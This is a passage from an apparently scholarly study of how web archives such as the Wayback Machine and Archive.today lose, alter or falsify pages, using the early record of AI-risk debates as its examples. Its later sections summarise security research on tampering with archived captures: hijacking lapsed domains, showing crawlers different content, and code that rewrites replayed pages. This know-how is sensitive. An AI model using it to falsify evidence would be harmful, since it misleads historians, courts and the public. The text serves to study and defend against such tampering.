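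Graham added that the Archive had repaired the breakdown. But when Nieman Lab repeated its count on 19 October, the total for the test period was lower than on 7 October. Neither of his explanations accounts for that, since late indexing should make the count rise. Some captures visible in early October were evidently no longer visible two weeks later. A historian who reports that the Wayback Machine has no capture of a page should therefore give the date of the search, and should repeat the search before basing an argument on the result.

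### Sites that keep the archive out

Site owners now cause a growing share of the gaps, mainly because of AI. Companies that train language models need large amounts of text, and publishers fear that these companies will copy it from the Wayback Machine when they can't get it from the publishers' own sites.

Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would let the Archive crawl only its homepage. In January 2026 Nieman Lab found 241 news sites in nine countries whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one of the Archive's four crawlers, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owned 87 percent of them. By May, a new count had found more than 340 local news sites blocking the Archive in the United States alone, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Many of these belong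 to large chains, including McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing.

The evidence that AI companies take text this way is mixed. Reddit said it had caught some of them doing it, according to The Verge's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*. The Guardian had no documented case and called its own limits a precaution. Andrew Deck, who reported the story for Nieman Lab, said none of the publishers he and his colleague spoke to could name a company that had done it to them. The Internet Archive, which is not a neutral party, quotes him in its *FAQ: Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*. It says it limits the rate of requests and watches for automated copying.

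Lozo (2026) reports in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that Graham was in talks with publishers in April 2026. The talks had not ended the blocks by June. *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today*, a petition announcement from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, still lists all three publications as blocking the archive.

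Publishers block the Archive in different ways, and a reader who finds no capture needs to know which way applies. The New York Times refuses the crawlers' requests, so the Archive has no new copies to show. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) explains that the Guardian lets the crawler in but has its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. A copy of a Guardian article can therefore exist even if ordinary readers can't see it. The Guardian's landing pages remain visible, so a headline may survive there without its article. For the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper, a search by address returns the exclusion message, so readers can't see captures from before the block either.

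In all these cases *c* is close to zero for the blocked pages, so the formula leaves the historian's starting probability almost unchanged. The absence of a 2026 Times article about AI from the Wayback Machine is no evidence that the Times did not publish it. The Times keeps its own archive, so the article is unlikely to disappear, but the public loses an outside copy that would show whether the publisher had since changed the wording. Reddit is a greater worry for the history of ideas, because its users can delete what they wrote and the Wayback Machine has no copies of threads started after August 2025.

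### The Extropians list

The most important gap in the early record of AI risk exists because the Extropians list was closed for its first years to protect members' privacy. In *History/archive of list* (Freeman, 1996), a message to the list, subscriber Tim Freeman told a newcomer who had asked for an archive that members needed a poster's permission to forward a message to anyone outside. Publishing the old posts would mean asking a great many people for permission or angering them, so he expected that nobody would do it and considered anything of value in them essentially lost.

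Freeman could think of two advantages of secrecy. Members could speak with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it, and some felt free to send copyrighted material because the list did not count as publication. He doubted that either was the real reason. He guessed that someone had once tried to sell the list's archives on an early online marketplace for information, but the one person he had asked refused to tell him.

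In June 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky heard that the early messages on the Extropy Institute's list had not been archived, and he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In *Re: Nextropians* (More, 1999), Max More, the institute's president, told him to relax and wrote that he himself had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed that at least a couple of other people did too. Copies therefore apparently existed in several hands, but none were public. If someone claims to have described a dangerous AI on the list in 1994, finding nothing on the public web is not evidence against the claim, but finding nothing in More's files could be.

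The list's archive seems to have been public from the summer of 1996, although by 2012 people were repeating that everything before 1998 was private. Freeman distinguished the "former list" from the current one, and he quoted a message of 25 July 1996 that gave the web address of the current list's archive. He had tried the address and it worked. Anyone who posted from that summer on was writing for a public archive, and the messages from 1996 and 1997 that survive online belong to it. This gives historians of AI risk about another year and a half of open discussion, from a time when Yudkowsky was still a teenager, that they can use without asking anyone's permission.

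The messages were public but hard to find. The archive's host had a robots.txt file that told search engines not to index it, so for years anyone could read the messages at their address, but Google returned none of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had taken part in the list, noticed this in 2012. He copied the messages to GitHub, a site programmers use to share files, and submitted the copy to Google. Before then, failing to find an early use of a phrase through Google was very weak evidence that the Extropians hadn't used it. A language model's failure to find an early use is the same kind of negative finding.

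All these copies were made years after the messages, so a capture of any of them is little help in dating a message. The surviving web pages of Freeman's message and More's both have a footer from the program that made them, dated 1 November 2002, which is six years after Freeman wrote and three years after More did. Wei Dai's copies were made ten years after those pages.

The public archives of the extropians mailing list have a gap. In March 2026 a programmer published *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable site built on Wei Dai's collection, with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. A former member replied that the list had run into technical trouble and restarted on a new platform, whose archive begins about a year and a half after the old collection ends. The programmer then added the newer messages, bringing the total to 256,000, but the gap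 remains. The old collection reportedly runs into 2003, so the gap probably includes part of that year, when Bostrom published his paper with the paperclip example. The two collections cannot show whether members were still posting during the gap. Anyone claiming that nobody on the list mentioned paperclips before some date in 2003 or 2004 would need to allow for those months.

### Whose words survive

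The people whose early thoughts on AI risk are easiest to find wrote in English, on a public mailing list, after the middle of 1996. Belonging to a circle whose members later became well known also helped, because admirers and old friends made the copies. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on a forum about effective charity, counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the list's prominent members. One reader replied that he was the right age to have joined, but his English had not been good enough and he had no regular internet access until 2004. Archives cannot preserve what people like him would have written if they had been able to take part.

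Others wrote anonymously. Freeman suggested that members who worried about their employers could post through an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's identity from an email. Even if those messages survive in full, their authors have no claim to priority, so the credit may go to the next person who made the same point under their own name.

A personal home page usually sits on one server and disappears when its owner dies, changes jobs or stops paying for the address. After that, the only copy is whatever the crawler saved. Many of the dead addresses in the Old Dominion study no longer had a registered domain name. Mailing list posts are easier to recover because every subscriber receives a copy and can put it back online, as Wei Dai did for a whole list.

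This produces a lopsided record, in which a reply often survives when the essay it answers does not. Most of the links in the Extropians messages are now dead, and the interactive version puts a button beside each one that looks for a capture. Where there is no capture, the message is still evidence that the page existed. If a post from 1998 gives the address of an essay and argues with it at length, a historian might reasonably be 95 percent sure, before searching the archive, that the essay existed. With 72 percent coverage, finding no capture lowers that only to 84 percent. The essay's wording is still lost, except for whatever the reply quoted.

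## Text changed after it was first published

A text first published in the relevant year may contain words added later. Authors correct themselves, publishers reissue old work, and site owners move files and repair broken links. Most of these changes are honest or merely careless. Tampering by the people who run an archive is a separate problem.

### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | What happens | Trace it usually leaves |
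|---|---|---|
| Author's revision | The author rewrites part of a page at the same address | Sometimes a dated note; otherwise a mismatch with earlier quotations |
| Re-typeset edition | A publisher sets an old text afresh, often as a PDF | A new title page, new section numbers, and names or addresses from the later period |
| Site migration | The owner moves the pages to another server or to new software | Footers and Last-Modified dates that cluster around the move; lost formatting or comments |
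| Bulk replacement | Someone runs a program that swaps one string of characters for another in every file | The same anachronism in many texts by different people |
| Unannounced policy edit | An organisation changes a page that sets out its current rules | Often nothing on the page; an outside copy has the old wording |

One text can go through several of these.

### Authors who revise

An author who revises openly makes the historian's work easier. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* is a sceptical post about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). By January 2011 it had more than 500 comments. On 6 January the author added a note saying that the text had been slightly improved but the conclusions were the same, and asking readers to allow for this when reading older comments. The note dates the change but does not identify the altered sentences, so a historian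 needs a capture from before that day to find them.

Other authors mark some changes and not others. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked the institute's plans for safe AI. The web page is dated 9 May 2003. Hibbard also emailed the critique to two mailing lists, SL4 and the AGI list, which was about artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied to both lists just after midnight on 10 May and quoted the critique at length, so his reply preserves much of the text as it stood within a day or so of the printed date.

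Hibbard evidently made the web page from the email. Both misspell "organizations" as "orgnaizations", and the page has a stray space in "super- intelligence" where the email broke the word across two lines. The page also contains later material. A note at the top refers to the institute's "more recent" theory of friendliness, and the closing paragraph discusses replies that arrived after 9 May. Hibbard put the note in square brackets, but he did not mark a small change in the first sentence, where "documents" became "Singularity Institute documents".

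The web page has a paragraph on simulation models and competing agents that does not appear in Yudkowsky's quotation. Hibbard may have added it later, or Yudkowsky may have cut it, as people often do when replying. A quotation is good evidence that the original contained the quoted words, but much weaker evidence that it contained nothing else.

Revision also affects what readers' reactions can prove. In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists links to two draft chapters for a book that Bostrom was editing. Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied on 10 June that the chapter on cognitive biases was excellent. The Wayback Machine's June 2012 capture of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, is a later draft, marked 31 August 2006. Hanson's praise shows that he knew the June draft, but it cannot show that he had seen any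 particular sentence in the August one.

### The rewritten addresses in the SL4 archive

The clearest case of a bulk replacement in the early record of AI risk is in the archive of SL4. The programmer Wei Dai, who rescued the Extropians messages, also hosts a copy of the SL4 archive. It includes a message of 12 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky argues with Hibbard, who wanted to make superintelligent machines safe by having human happiness reinforce their behaviour. Yudkowsky answers that a machine able to modify itself would remove any part of itself that could change its goals, and so would keep the goals it already had.

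The message refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* at intelligence.org/CFAI. In 2002 the institute's web address was singinst.org, which it used until about 2013. The new address appears seven times on the page, once in Yudkowsky's signature. Directly below it, he still describes himself as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the footer, a program called hypermail generated the page on 17 July 2013.

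Judging by its links, this page in its present form is no older than about 2013. The message itself may be older, because a link gives an earliest date only for the words of the link, and somebody may have changed those alone. The links therefore do not establish that somebody wrote the message around 2013 and backdated it.

The details fit a replacement of the institute's address wherever it occurred much better than a forgery. Hibbard's reply, sent the next day, contains intelligence.org four times, always in lines quoted from Yudkowsky. An author tidying up his own old posts would have had no reason to edit other people's. A link to Hibbard's site at the University of Wisconsin is unchanged in both messages, as is Yudkowsky's email address at the top of his own.

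The footers also suggest that one automatic process generated the pages. Both pages have the same time, 04:00:41. The page for a message of 15 February 2004, in which Yudkowsky refers to a "paperclip optimization process", has 04:00:45, so Hypermail processed fourteen months of messages in four seconds.

### How an outside copy exposes the change

A reply that quotes a message normally protects the message from forgery, because a forger would have to alter both. This protection fails when a program replaces text in every file, since it changes the message and the reply with no extra effort. The two December pages show the same wrong address, and only a copy outside the archive can reveal the change.

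Hibbard kept such copies on his university site. One is Yudkowsky's message of 10 May 2003, which answers the critique. Yudkowsky addressed it to SL4 and the AGI list, and Hibbard's copy came through the AGI list. The institute's address appears five times in the copy, including in the signature, and is singinst.org each time. A line recording delivery to Hibbard's mailbox is dated the same morning, so the message's date does not depend only on Yudkowsky's computer.

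Because that copy came through the other list, there is still a remote possibility that SL4's own software altered the messages as it sent them out. Hibbard's extract from a message of 29 May 2003 rules this out, because Yudkowsky sent that message only to SL4 and the signature in the extract still reads singinst.org.

Set out in order of date, the surviving copies show that the address depends on who kept the message:

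| Message | Where the copy is | Institute's address |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 12 December 2002 | SL4 archive | intelligence.org |
| Hibbard, 13 December 2002 | SL4 archive | intelligence.org |
| Yudkowsky, 10 May 2003 | Hibbard's site | singinst.org |
| Yudkowsky, 29 May 2003 | Hibbard's site | singinst.org |
| Yudkowsky, 15 February 2004 | SL4 archive | intelligence.org |
| Hanson, 10 June 2006 | Archive of the restarted Extropians list | singinst.org |

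If every copy were faithful, the institute would have used the new address in 2002, returned to the old one by May 2003, to the new one by early 2004 and to the old one again by 2006. A far simpler explanation is that one archive has changed.

The copies in the table differ in how independent they are. Hibbard's own reply of 11 May 2003 exists on a second host and also quotes singinst.org, but it probably came from the same person's files, so it adds little independent evidence. Hanson's message adds more, because somebody else wrote it and another list's archive kept it. In August 2021, Ngo asked in *SL4 in more legible format* for the whole list as a single file, and one person answered with a script that downloaded the archive's pages one by one. If the script ran on the rewritten pages, the new file and any later copies of it have the same wrong addresses.

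This evidence does not include both an altered and an unaltered copy of the same message. No outside copy of the December 2002 message seems to be public. The best places to look for one are the mailboxes of former subscribers, at least one of whom kept his own SL4 mail from 2002 onwards. Comparing copies is easier for the message of 10 May 2003, since the SL4 archive should hold it as well. The message about the draft chapters, Yudkowsky (2006), *Two draft papers*, could also be compared. Hibbard's copy shows that the message went to SL4 and at least five other lists. The copy also preserves the Message-ID, a code that the sender's software attaches to each email. Two copies with the same Message-ID come from the same sending, so any difference in the body arose later.

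### When it happened, and what still stands

Hypermail builds web pages from stored mail, so the footer does not show exactly when the addresses were replaced. Somebody may have changed them in the stored mail before the July 2013 run, or in the finished pages at any time afterwards, which would have left the footers unchanged. The first is more likely, because the institute had recently moved by that summer and its old links needed repair. Repairing them was also the likely motive, though whoever did it seems to have left no explanation.

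An early date in a page's footer is better evidence that the text was not changed long afterwards. The Extropians pages that hypermail built in November 2002, such as the one for a message by Yudkowsky filed under September 2000, cannot contain an address from 2013 unless somebody edited them later.

The dates of the SL4 messages are probably accurate. They sit in a separate field that a search-and-replace for the institute's address would not change, and the messages run in the right order, with Hibbard answering about sixteen and a half hours after Yudkowsky wrote. The text of the arguments is probably intact too. Hibbard answers Yudkowsky point by point, and his answers make sense only as replies to those points. The outside copies from May 2003 show the two men continuing the same quarrel about reinforcement learning. A domain name also almost never occurs in ordinary prose, so replacing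 it leaves the surrounding sentences intact. Replacing a common word, or the institute's name, could have done much more damage.

The replacement can mislead a researcher who wants to read what Yudkowsky was recommending in 2002. They may look up intelligence.org/CFAI in the Wayback Machine, find nothing from that year, and conclude that the archive missed the essay. The essay was at singinst.org, so the search has to start there. Anyone who quotes the message should restore the old address or mention the change.

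On LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, a similar replacement seems to have been less thorough. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a recruitment notice signed "Anna", has an update dated 25 March 2010. The update asks applicants to write to an address at intelligence.org, three years too early, but it also links to www.singinst.org. Replacing every "singinst.org" would have changed that link too, so somebody either changed only the email addresses or edited this one by hand. A partly changed text is easier to recognise because the old and new forms both appear in it.

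### Old texts in new editions

Readers now usually see *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the essay that Yudkowsky kept recommending, in a different form. The essay set out how to design an AI whose goals would stay benevolent as it improved itself. Version 1.0 appeared on 15 June 2001, after several numbered drafts. The current PDF has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's name and logo on its title page, gives 2001 as the year in its recommended citation, and explains that the institute used to have another name.

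The edition's contents indicate when it was made. Some of its links lead to Wayback Machine captures made on 22 July 2011, so the publisher made it after that day. The name on the title page moves the earliest date to about 2013. The body text changed too. The preface gives an intelligence.org address for contacting "the Singularity Institute", a combination that no reader saw in 2001.

The section numbers have also changed. In May 2003, Hibbard's critique cited section 4.2.1 for a passage on government regulation and section 3.4.4 for the definition of friendliness. In the current edition, regulation is in 6.2.1 and the definition is in 5.6.3, while 4.2.1 is about pain and pleasure and 3.4.4 does not exist. A reader who looks up Hibbard's references in the PDF could easily accuse him of inventing them. Section numbers can also help with dating, since a document that cites 4.2.1 for regulation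 must draw on the older numbering, directly or through someone else's citation.

New typesetting rarely changes an argument, but a claim about who published an idea first can depend on one sentence. The current edition includes a sceptic's scenario in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The scenario is an early version of the idea behind the paperclip example. A historian who cites it as evidence of what Yudkowsky had published by June 2001 is relying on a file made at least ten years later. The passage is probably original, but to prove it the historian needs a capture of the essay at its old address, or someone else's quotation of the passage from those years.

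An openly dated reissue can make arguments look newer than they are. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 blog debate on whether a single AI could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. The book gives 2013 as its year and the renamed institute as its publisher, so a reader who relies on the title page will date the arguments five years too late. Relying on the citation in *Creating Friendly AI* leads to the opposite mistake of dating a few of its words about twelve years too early.

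### A wiki entry that changed its account of its own origins

Wikis should be easier to check, because their software stores every version. LessWrong's wiki has an entry on the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity in the process. The entry's revision history shows that editors changed its title, the lesson it draws and its account of where the idea came from.

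Some copies of the revision history are hard to read. On the site, formatting presumably distinguishes deleted words from added ones. A plain-text copy loses that formatting and runs the two together, so the new title appears as "PaperclipSquiggle Maximizer". The copy also lacks the dates and the editors' names. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for research discussion, shows some of the same revisions in a different order, so readers can't tell when a revision was made from its position on the page.

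The order can still be worked out from the words. If one revision adds a phrase and another deletes it, the addition came first. One revision deletes a credit to Bostrom (2003) and adds that the idea arose in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. Another deletes the conversations and adds that Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the Extropians list. So the entry gave three accounts, in this order:

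1. Bostrom described the idea first, in 2003.
2. Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed it in conversation, around 2003.
3. Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians list.

The lesson of the story changed too. In the early version, a competent designer gives an AI a harmless-looking goal and the AI pursues it to disaster. The revision with the conversations renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer" and replaced the paperclips with tiny molecular shapes. According to this revision, readers had taken the example to illustrate outer alignment failure, in which people give an AI the wrong goal, but its original point was inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI one goal and its training leaves it with another. A later revision attributed this reading to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it. This was an improvement because it reported what he said afterwards instead of making a claim about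 what he had originally meant.

Readers who consulted the entry at different times could therefore have cited the same page for three different origins. The revisions are good evidence of what the wiki's editors believed and that they changed their minds, but not of what happened in 2003, because the editors were writing years later and one of the people whose credit was at stake had founded the site. Establishing who had the idea first requires sources from the time.

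A historian who cites such an entry should give the date and time of the version used. An outside capture is also worth having, because the site keeps the revision history and a migration could damage it. The copies without dates show how easily such details are lost.

### Safety pages at AI companies

AI companies also publish promises on pages they can edit at any time, usually without a public revision history. When a company removes a promise, the removal happened between the last archived capture with the text and the first without it.

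Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. The Washington Post reported that the Internet Archive's copy from 30 January still had the list, so Google removed it between 30 January and 4 February.

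Google disclosed this change in a note added to its 2018 announcement, telling readers that it had updated the principles. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new version in a blog post. They pointed to a global contest for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. The archived copy let reporters compare the old list with the new text and see exactly what Google had removed. An archived copy of a script-built page may include a paragraph captured on another date, but that is only a slight concern here because Google itself confirmed the revision.

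A case at Anthropic was less clear. In 2023 Anthropic and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policy pages for changes, noticed that Anthropic had removed those commitments from its transparency hub, the part of its website that describes its safety work. On 5 March 2025 TechCrunch reported that the removal had happened the previous week. Anthropic said that it still stood by the commitments, that the hub still reflected them, and that it would add a section to avoid confusion.

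Earlier copies of the page can establish that Anthropic removed the wording, but not whether it had dropped the commitments, because a company can keep a promise it no longer displays or break one that is still on its site. Showing a change of policy requires evidence of conduct or a statement like the one Google made. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter safety practices, so it has an interest in finding companies that weaken their commitments. That interest could affect which edits it publicises, but anyone can check the wording itself against an archived copy.

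Some policies are easier to track, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to the abilities of its models. Anthropic publishes the policy in numbered versions with a list of changes, so a reader can compare two versions without relying on a crawler to have saved the earlier one. The company still controls both files and writes the list of changes, so anyone who expects to rely on the wording later should save a copy in an outside archive on the day they read it.

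## Deliberate falsification of archived pages

A copy in an outside archive shows what a page used to contain only if nobody has falsified the copy. The site's owner, or an outsider with no connection to the site, can usually change only what the archive displays when it replays the page. The archive's operators can change the stored file itself, and so can an intruder who gets far enough into the archive. Rosenthal (2017), in *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine*, considers damage to the stored file more serious, because an archive can repair its replay software but cannot recover what it has lost.

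### Outsiders

In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner of the University of Washington changed what visitors to the Wayback Machine saw on a Reuters home page captured on 1 September 2011, as they describe in *Rewriting History*. The page had used material from projecthaile.com, an address that nobody owned by 2017. They bought the address and put their own content there, so visitors saw the cover image of a 2017 computer security conference instead of a political opinion piece with a picture of President Obama. The researchers chose content that nobody could take for real and switched it off once they knew that it worked. They never broke into the archive, and its stored copy of the page did not change.

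The trick worked because replay sometimes fetches a file from the live web, where the current owner of the file's address controls its contents. Files that the archive never captured can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose a page from 2000 needs a script that the archive lacks. The owner of the script's address can publish one now and have it archived. The Wayback Machine uses the capture closest in date to the page, so it inserts this script, the only one captured, into the page from 2000. Later captures don't replace it because their dates are further from 2000.

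Advertisers and others whose code was on the original page can also alter the archived copy. Browsers normally keep content from different sites apart, but an archive serves everything from its own address, so embedded code can rewrite the page around it. This works only if someone planted the code before the capture.

Lerner (2017), in *Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web*, found that 73 percent of 2,692 sites that had ranked among the 500 most popular in some year were open to at least one of these attacks. The figure was 80 percent for 7,000 sites sampled from the top million. The most dangerous attacks let someone rewrite a whole page without having planted anything in advance, and 38 percent of the popular sites and 65 percent of the larger sample were open to those.

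These figures can make the risk seem greater than it is, because a capture counted as "open to attack" was open only to the owner of one particular address. The popular sites had 2,077 possible attackers between them, and just over half of those could alter captures of only one site. Google Analytics could have altered captures of 108 sites, the most of any address owner. Only 83 of the relevant addresses had no owner and were available for anyone to buy.

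Lerner also checked 840 archived addresses cited in American legal documents. Of these, 57 were exposed to interference from the live web, and in 37 cases the attacker could have controlled the whole page. None of them depended on an address that was for sale. The study found no sign that anyone had tampered with these pages, but it was very unlikely to detect tampering because an attacker can switch most of the attacks on for a day and then off again.

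The share of popular sites vulnerable to interference from the live web rose from 22 percent for captures from 2007 to nearly 80 percent for those from 2017, probably because sites came to rely more on scripts.

The Internet Archive made two changes before the study appeared. It began telling browsers not to load anything from outside the archive when they replay a page, which blocked many attacks of the kind used on the Reuters page. It also introduced the "About this capture" list of component dates. The list lets a reader notice that a page from 2000 contains a script from 2017, but it doesn't stop anyone from supplying a missing file.

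### Site owners

To falsify an archived page, an outsider has to find an accidental flaw in it and obtain the right address. The page's owner can plant any code they like before the page is archived. The owner also runs the server, so they can see each request and choose what to send back.

Kirchner and colleagues tested what owners could do with these advantages. They set up ten websites and had each of eight archives save at least 195 pages from them. Each page had an unguessable random address, so its first visitor was almost certainly the archive's crawler. The crawlers were easy to recognise. All of the Wayback Machine's requests came from a network registered to the Internet Archive, and 21 saved pages were enough to reveal all 19 machines it used during the study. Three smaller archives each used a single machine. Archive.today was the hardest to identify, with 47 machines on 27 networks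 and more appearing as the tests went on.

A website owner who recognises an archive's crawler can send it a different page from the one everybody else gets. The stored file then has no trace of the deception, because it records what the server sent. A company could in principle show a safety commitment to the Wayback Machine and to nobody else. The capture would be genuine and its date correct, but the public would never have been able to read the commitment on the company's website.

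Owners can also write code that runs only in the archived copy of a page, because archives drop some of the page's own restrictions when they copy it. In the researchers' example, a page that reads "Red Dragons" on the live web reads "Blue Sharks" in the archive. This worked on all eight archives.

In a third method, code inside the capture fetches fresh content each time a reader opens it, so the owner can keep changing the page years after the capture date. This worked on seven of the eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, though in Megalodon it worked only in a simplified view of the page. The researchers got around the Internet Archive's 2017 restriction because it did not cover every page of the archive's own site. The method failed on Archive.today, which strips out all running code. However, an owner could block Archive.today's crawler, so that readers would have to rely on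 an archive the owner controlled.

The researchers attacked only their own pages and did not look for attacks by others, but they give reasons why someone might carry one out. News sites often rewrite articles without notice, and governments take pages down. The operator of a fraudulent site may want to deny later what the site showed visitors.

The researchers wrote to all eight archives on 11 April 2025, and all but Megalodon replied. Perma.cc did the most. By 30 April it had explained why it was vulnerable and published patches to prevent fresh content from being fetched. It thought that site owners' ability to recognise its crawler was "hard to avoid". Megalodon had already secured its normal view early in the year but had missed the simplified view. The Internet Archive replied in May that it was still considering the findings, and by October it was discussing them with the researchers.

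Two later accounts mention no further repairs: TU Braunschweig's December press release *Memories at risk* (2025) and the abstract of an Elbsides conference talk, *We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia* (2026). Repairs may have been made without being announced. Until the Internet Archive says it has fixed the problem, a reader should assume that the owner of a script-heavy site could still alter the site's captures in the Wayback Machine.

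These methods all affect only later captures. Someone who owns an old page today cannot plant code in a capture made in 2003. At most, they could supply a file that the old page references but the archive never saved, which an outsider could also do.

### The archive's operator

Archive.today resisted manipulation by site owners better than any other archive in those tests. But in February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that someone with inside access had altered its captures.

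Nobody has publicly established who runs Archive.today. The blogger Jani Patokallio published an investigation into its ownership in 2023. In January 2026, Archive.today's CAPTCHA page began making visitors' browsers send repeated requests to his blog, a way of overloading a site until it fails. On 7 February, English Wikipedia editors opened a formal discussion on whether to stop linking to the service.

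The evidence of altered captures emerged on 18 February. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that Patokallio's name had replaced an alias of the operator in some archived pages. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, called it a temporary find-and-replace and linked to copies of the altered pages that someone had saved in Megalodon on 19 and 20 February. The commenter also said that captures of some social media pages showed Patokallio as the signed-in user. Archive.today was attacking Patokallio's blog at the time, so a software fault is very unlikely to explain the changes, and an unknown intruder is not much more likely.

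On 20 February the editors decided to stop using the service and remove the existing links. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that there were more than 695,000 of these, on about 400,000 pages, and that editors were to delete an archive link if the original page was still online and otherwise switch to another archive. Some links cannot be replaced. 3DTested gives an estimate of 15 percent, which would be about 104,000 links. The French Wikipedia also blocked the service, but an administrator declined to block it on every Wikimedia site without a wider discussion.

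Some editors thought the decision hasty. One pointed out that it came little more than seven hours after the report of tampering, and asked how anyone could conclude from a single case that the service falsified captures in general. Mitchsavl replied that the operator already had a history of malicious practices. A few days earlier, Mitchsavl had told a different critic that an operator willing to alter captures in a private quarrel could alter many more with an automated tool. The editor who objected to generalising is probably right about most of the collection. Nobody has shown tampering beyond a few pages connected with the quarrel, and an Archive.today capture of a computer science department's home page, for example, is very likely faithful. But Wikipedia's readers could not tell which captures the operator might want to alter.

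Archive.today's way of keeping site owners out does not protect a capture from the operator, and may make tampering harder to detect. The service processes each page into a fixed final form and does not store its captures in WARC files, so anyone who suspects a change has no original file to ask for. It is also run anonymously, so no board or named staff member can answer for what happened. The unknown person who replaced the institute's address throughout the SL4 archive used the same simple technique, apparently just to repair old links.

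### Intruders

In autumn 2024, intruders broke into the Internet Archive's systems and stole a database of user accounts. BTW Media dates the breach to 28 September and puts the number of records at 31,081,179. On 9 October, visitors saw a pop-up announcing the theft. Someone had inserted it through a script that the site sends to every browser. In the same days, floods of fake requests knocked the site offline. The intruders, or somebody else, later emailed users through the Archive's helpdesk system. Nobody has established whether one group did all this.

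The Archive has consistently said that its collections were unharmed. On 10 October, Seed Daily carried a statement by Brewster Kahle that the data "has not been corrupted", and a week later the Internet Archive said its stored data was safe. The Wayback Machine came back on 13 October, at first in read-only form. No evidence has appeared that anyone tampered with a capture. However, BTW Media notes that the Archive has not published how it checked its holdings, so the public has to rely on its assurances.

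The pop-up matters more here than the stolen passwords because whoever inserted it could, for a time, change what the Archive's site sent to readers' browsers. The same access might have let them change how archived pages looked without altering the stored files. Nothing suggests that they tried, and any such change would have ended when the Archive removed the script. Still, an early October 2024 screenshot of an archived page is slightly weaker evidence than one taken a month later, and anyone relying on the earlier one should look at the capture again.

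Altering the stored files without detection would be much harder. An intruder would need to gain access to the storage, change the right record among hundreds of billions, and update its digest. Even then, the change could be discovered if someone had already downloaded or quoted the page.

### Comparing archives

Comparing archives can help settle a claim that archived pages were falsified, as in the case of Joy-Ann Reid, an American television presenter. In December 2017 she apologised for posts about gay people that she had written on her blog roughly ten years earlier. When more posts came to light in April 2018, she and her lawyers claimed that someone had fabricated them by hacking the blog, the archived copies or both. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering and added that different entities had archived some of the disputed posts on different dates.

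Reporters then found the posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and in Archive.today. Rosenthal concluded that an attack on the Wayback Machine was improbable, since the attacker would have had to compromise all three archives. The Library used the same capture technology as the Wayback Machine but stored its files separately, while Archive.today used its own technology for both capture and storage. Archive.today has been less reassuring as evidence since February 2026, though its operator had no known quarrel with Reid.

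The matching copies show that the live blog served those posts when the crawlers visited, but not who put them there. If somebody had broken into the blog before the captures, every archive would hold the same false posts. During the dispute, the blog's robots.txt file began to exclude the Wayback Machine, whose software then automatically hid all its captures of the blog. A site owner can therefore hide captures without an attack.

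Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an operator or intruder has falsified a particular capture. If two archives are fully independent, the chance that both copies are false is one in a million, and the chance that both are false in the same way is lower still. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the site's owner fed false text to every crawler, a second copy does not reduce that chance.

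A copy in a second archive corroborates a page's text only from the date of that copy. If the Wayback Machine captured a page in 2003 and another archive captured the same text in 2009, the second copy confirms that the text was online by 2009, but the evidence for the six years before that still depends on the Wayback Machine alone.

### Raw files, hashes and signatures

Searching the raw main file for a disputed sentence helps to date the sentence. It also defeats most tricks that depend on replay, because an outsider cannot change that file without breaking into the archive. Rosenthal recommends using the stored file, not the page as a browser displays it, for legal evidence and other critical purposes, whatever tests of authenticity a court may apply. Kirchner and colleagues warn that even experts may struggle to spot hostile code in a complicated modern page. In a short page from 2003,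 it is usually easy to see whether there is any code.

A hash is the kind of digest that a WARC record can hold. A reader who recorded a file's hash in 2020 can recalculate it in 2026 to see whether the file has changed. This works well for ordinary files. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and colleagues, tested the method on whole replayed pages, using the 16,627 captures that *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* replayed 39 times. Of these captures, 88.45 percent produced more than one hash, and about a sixth of those produced a different hash every time.

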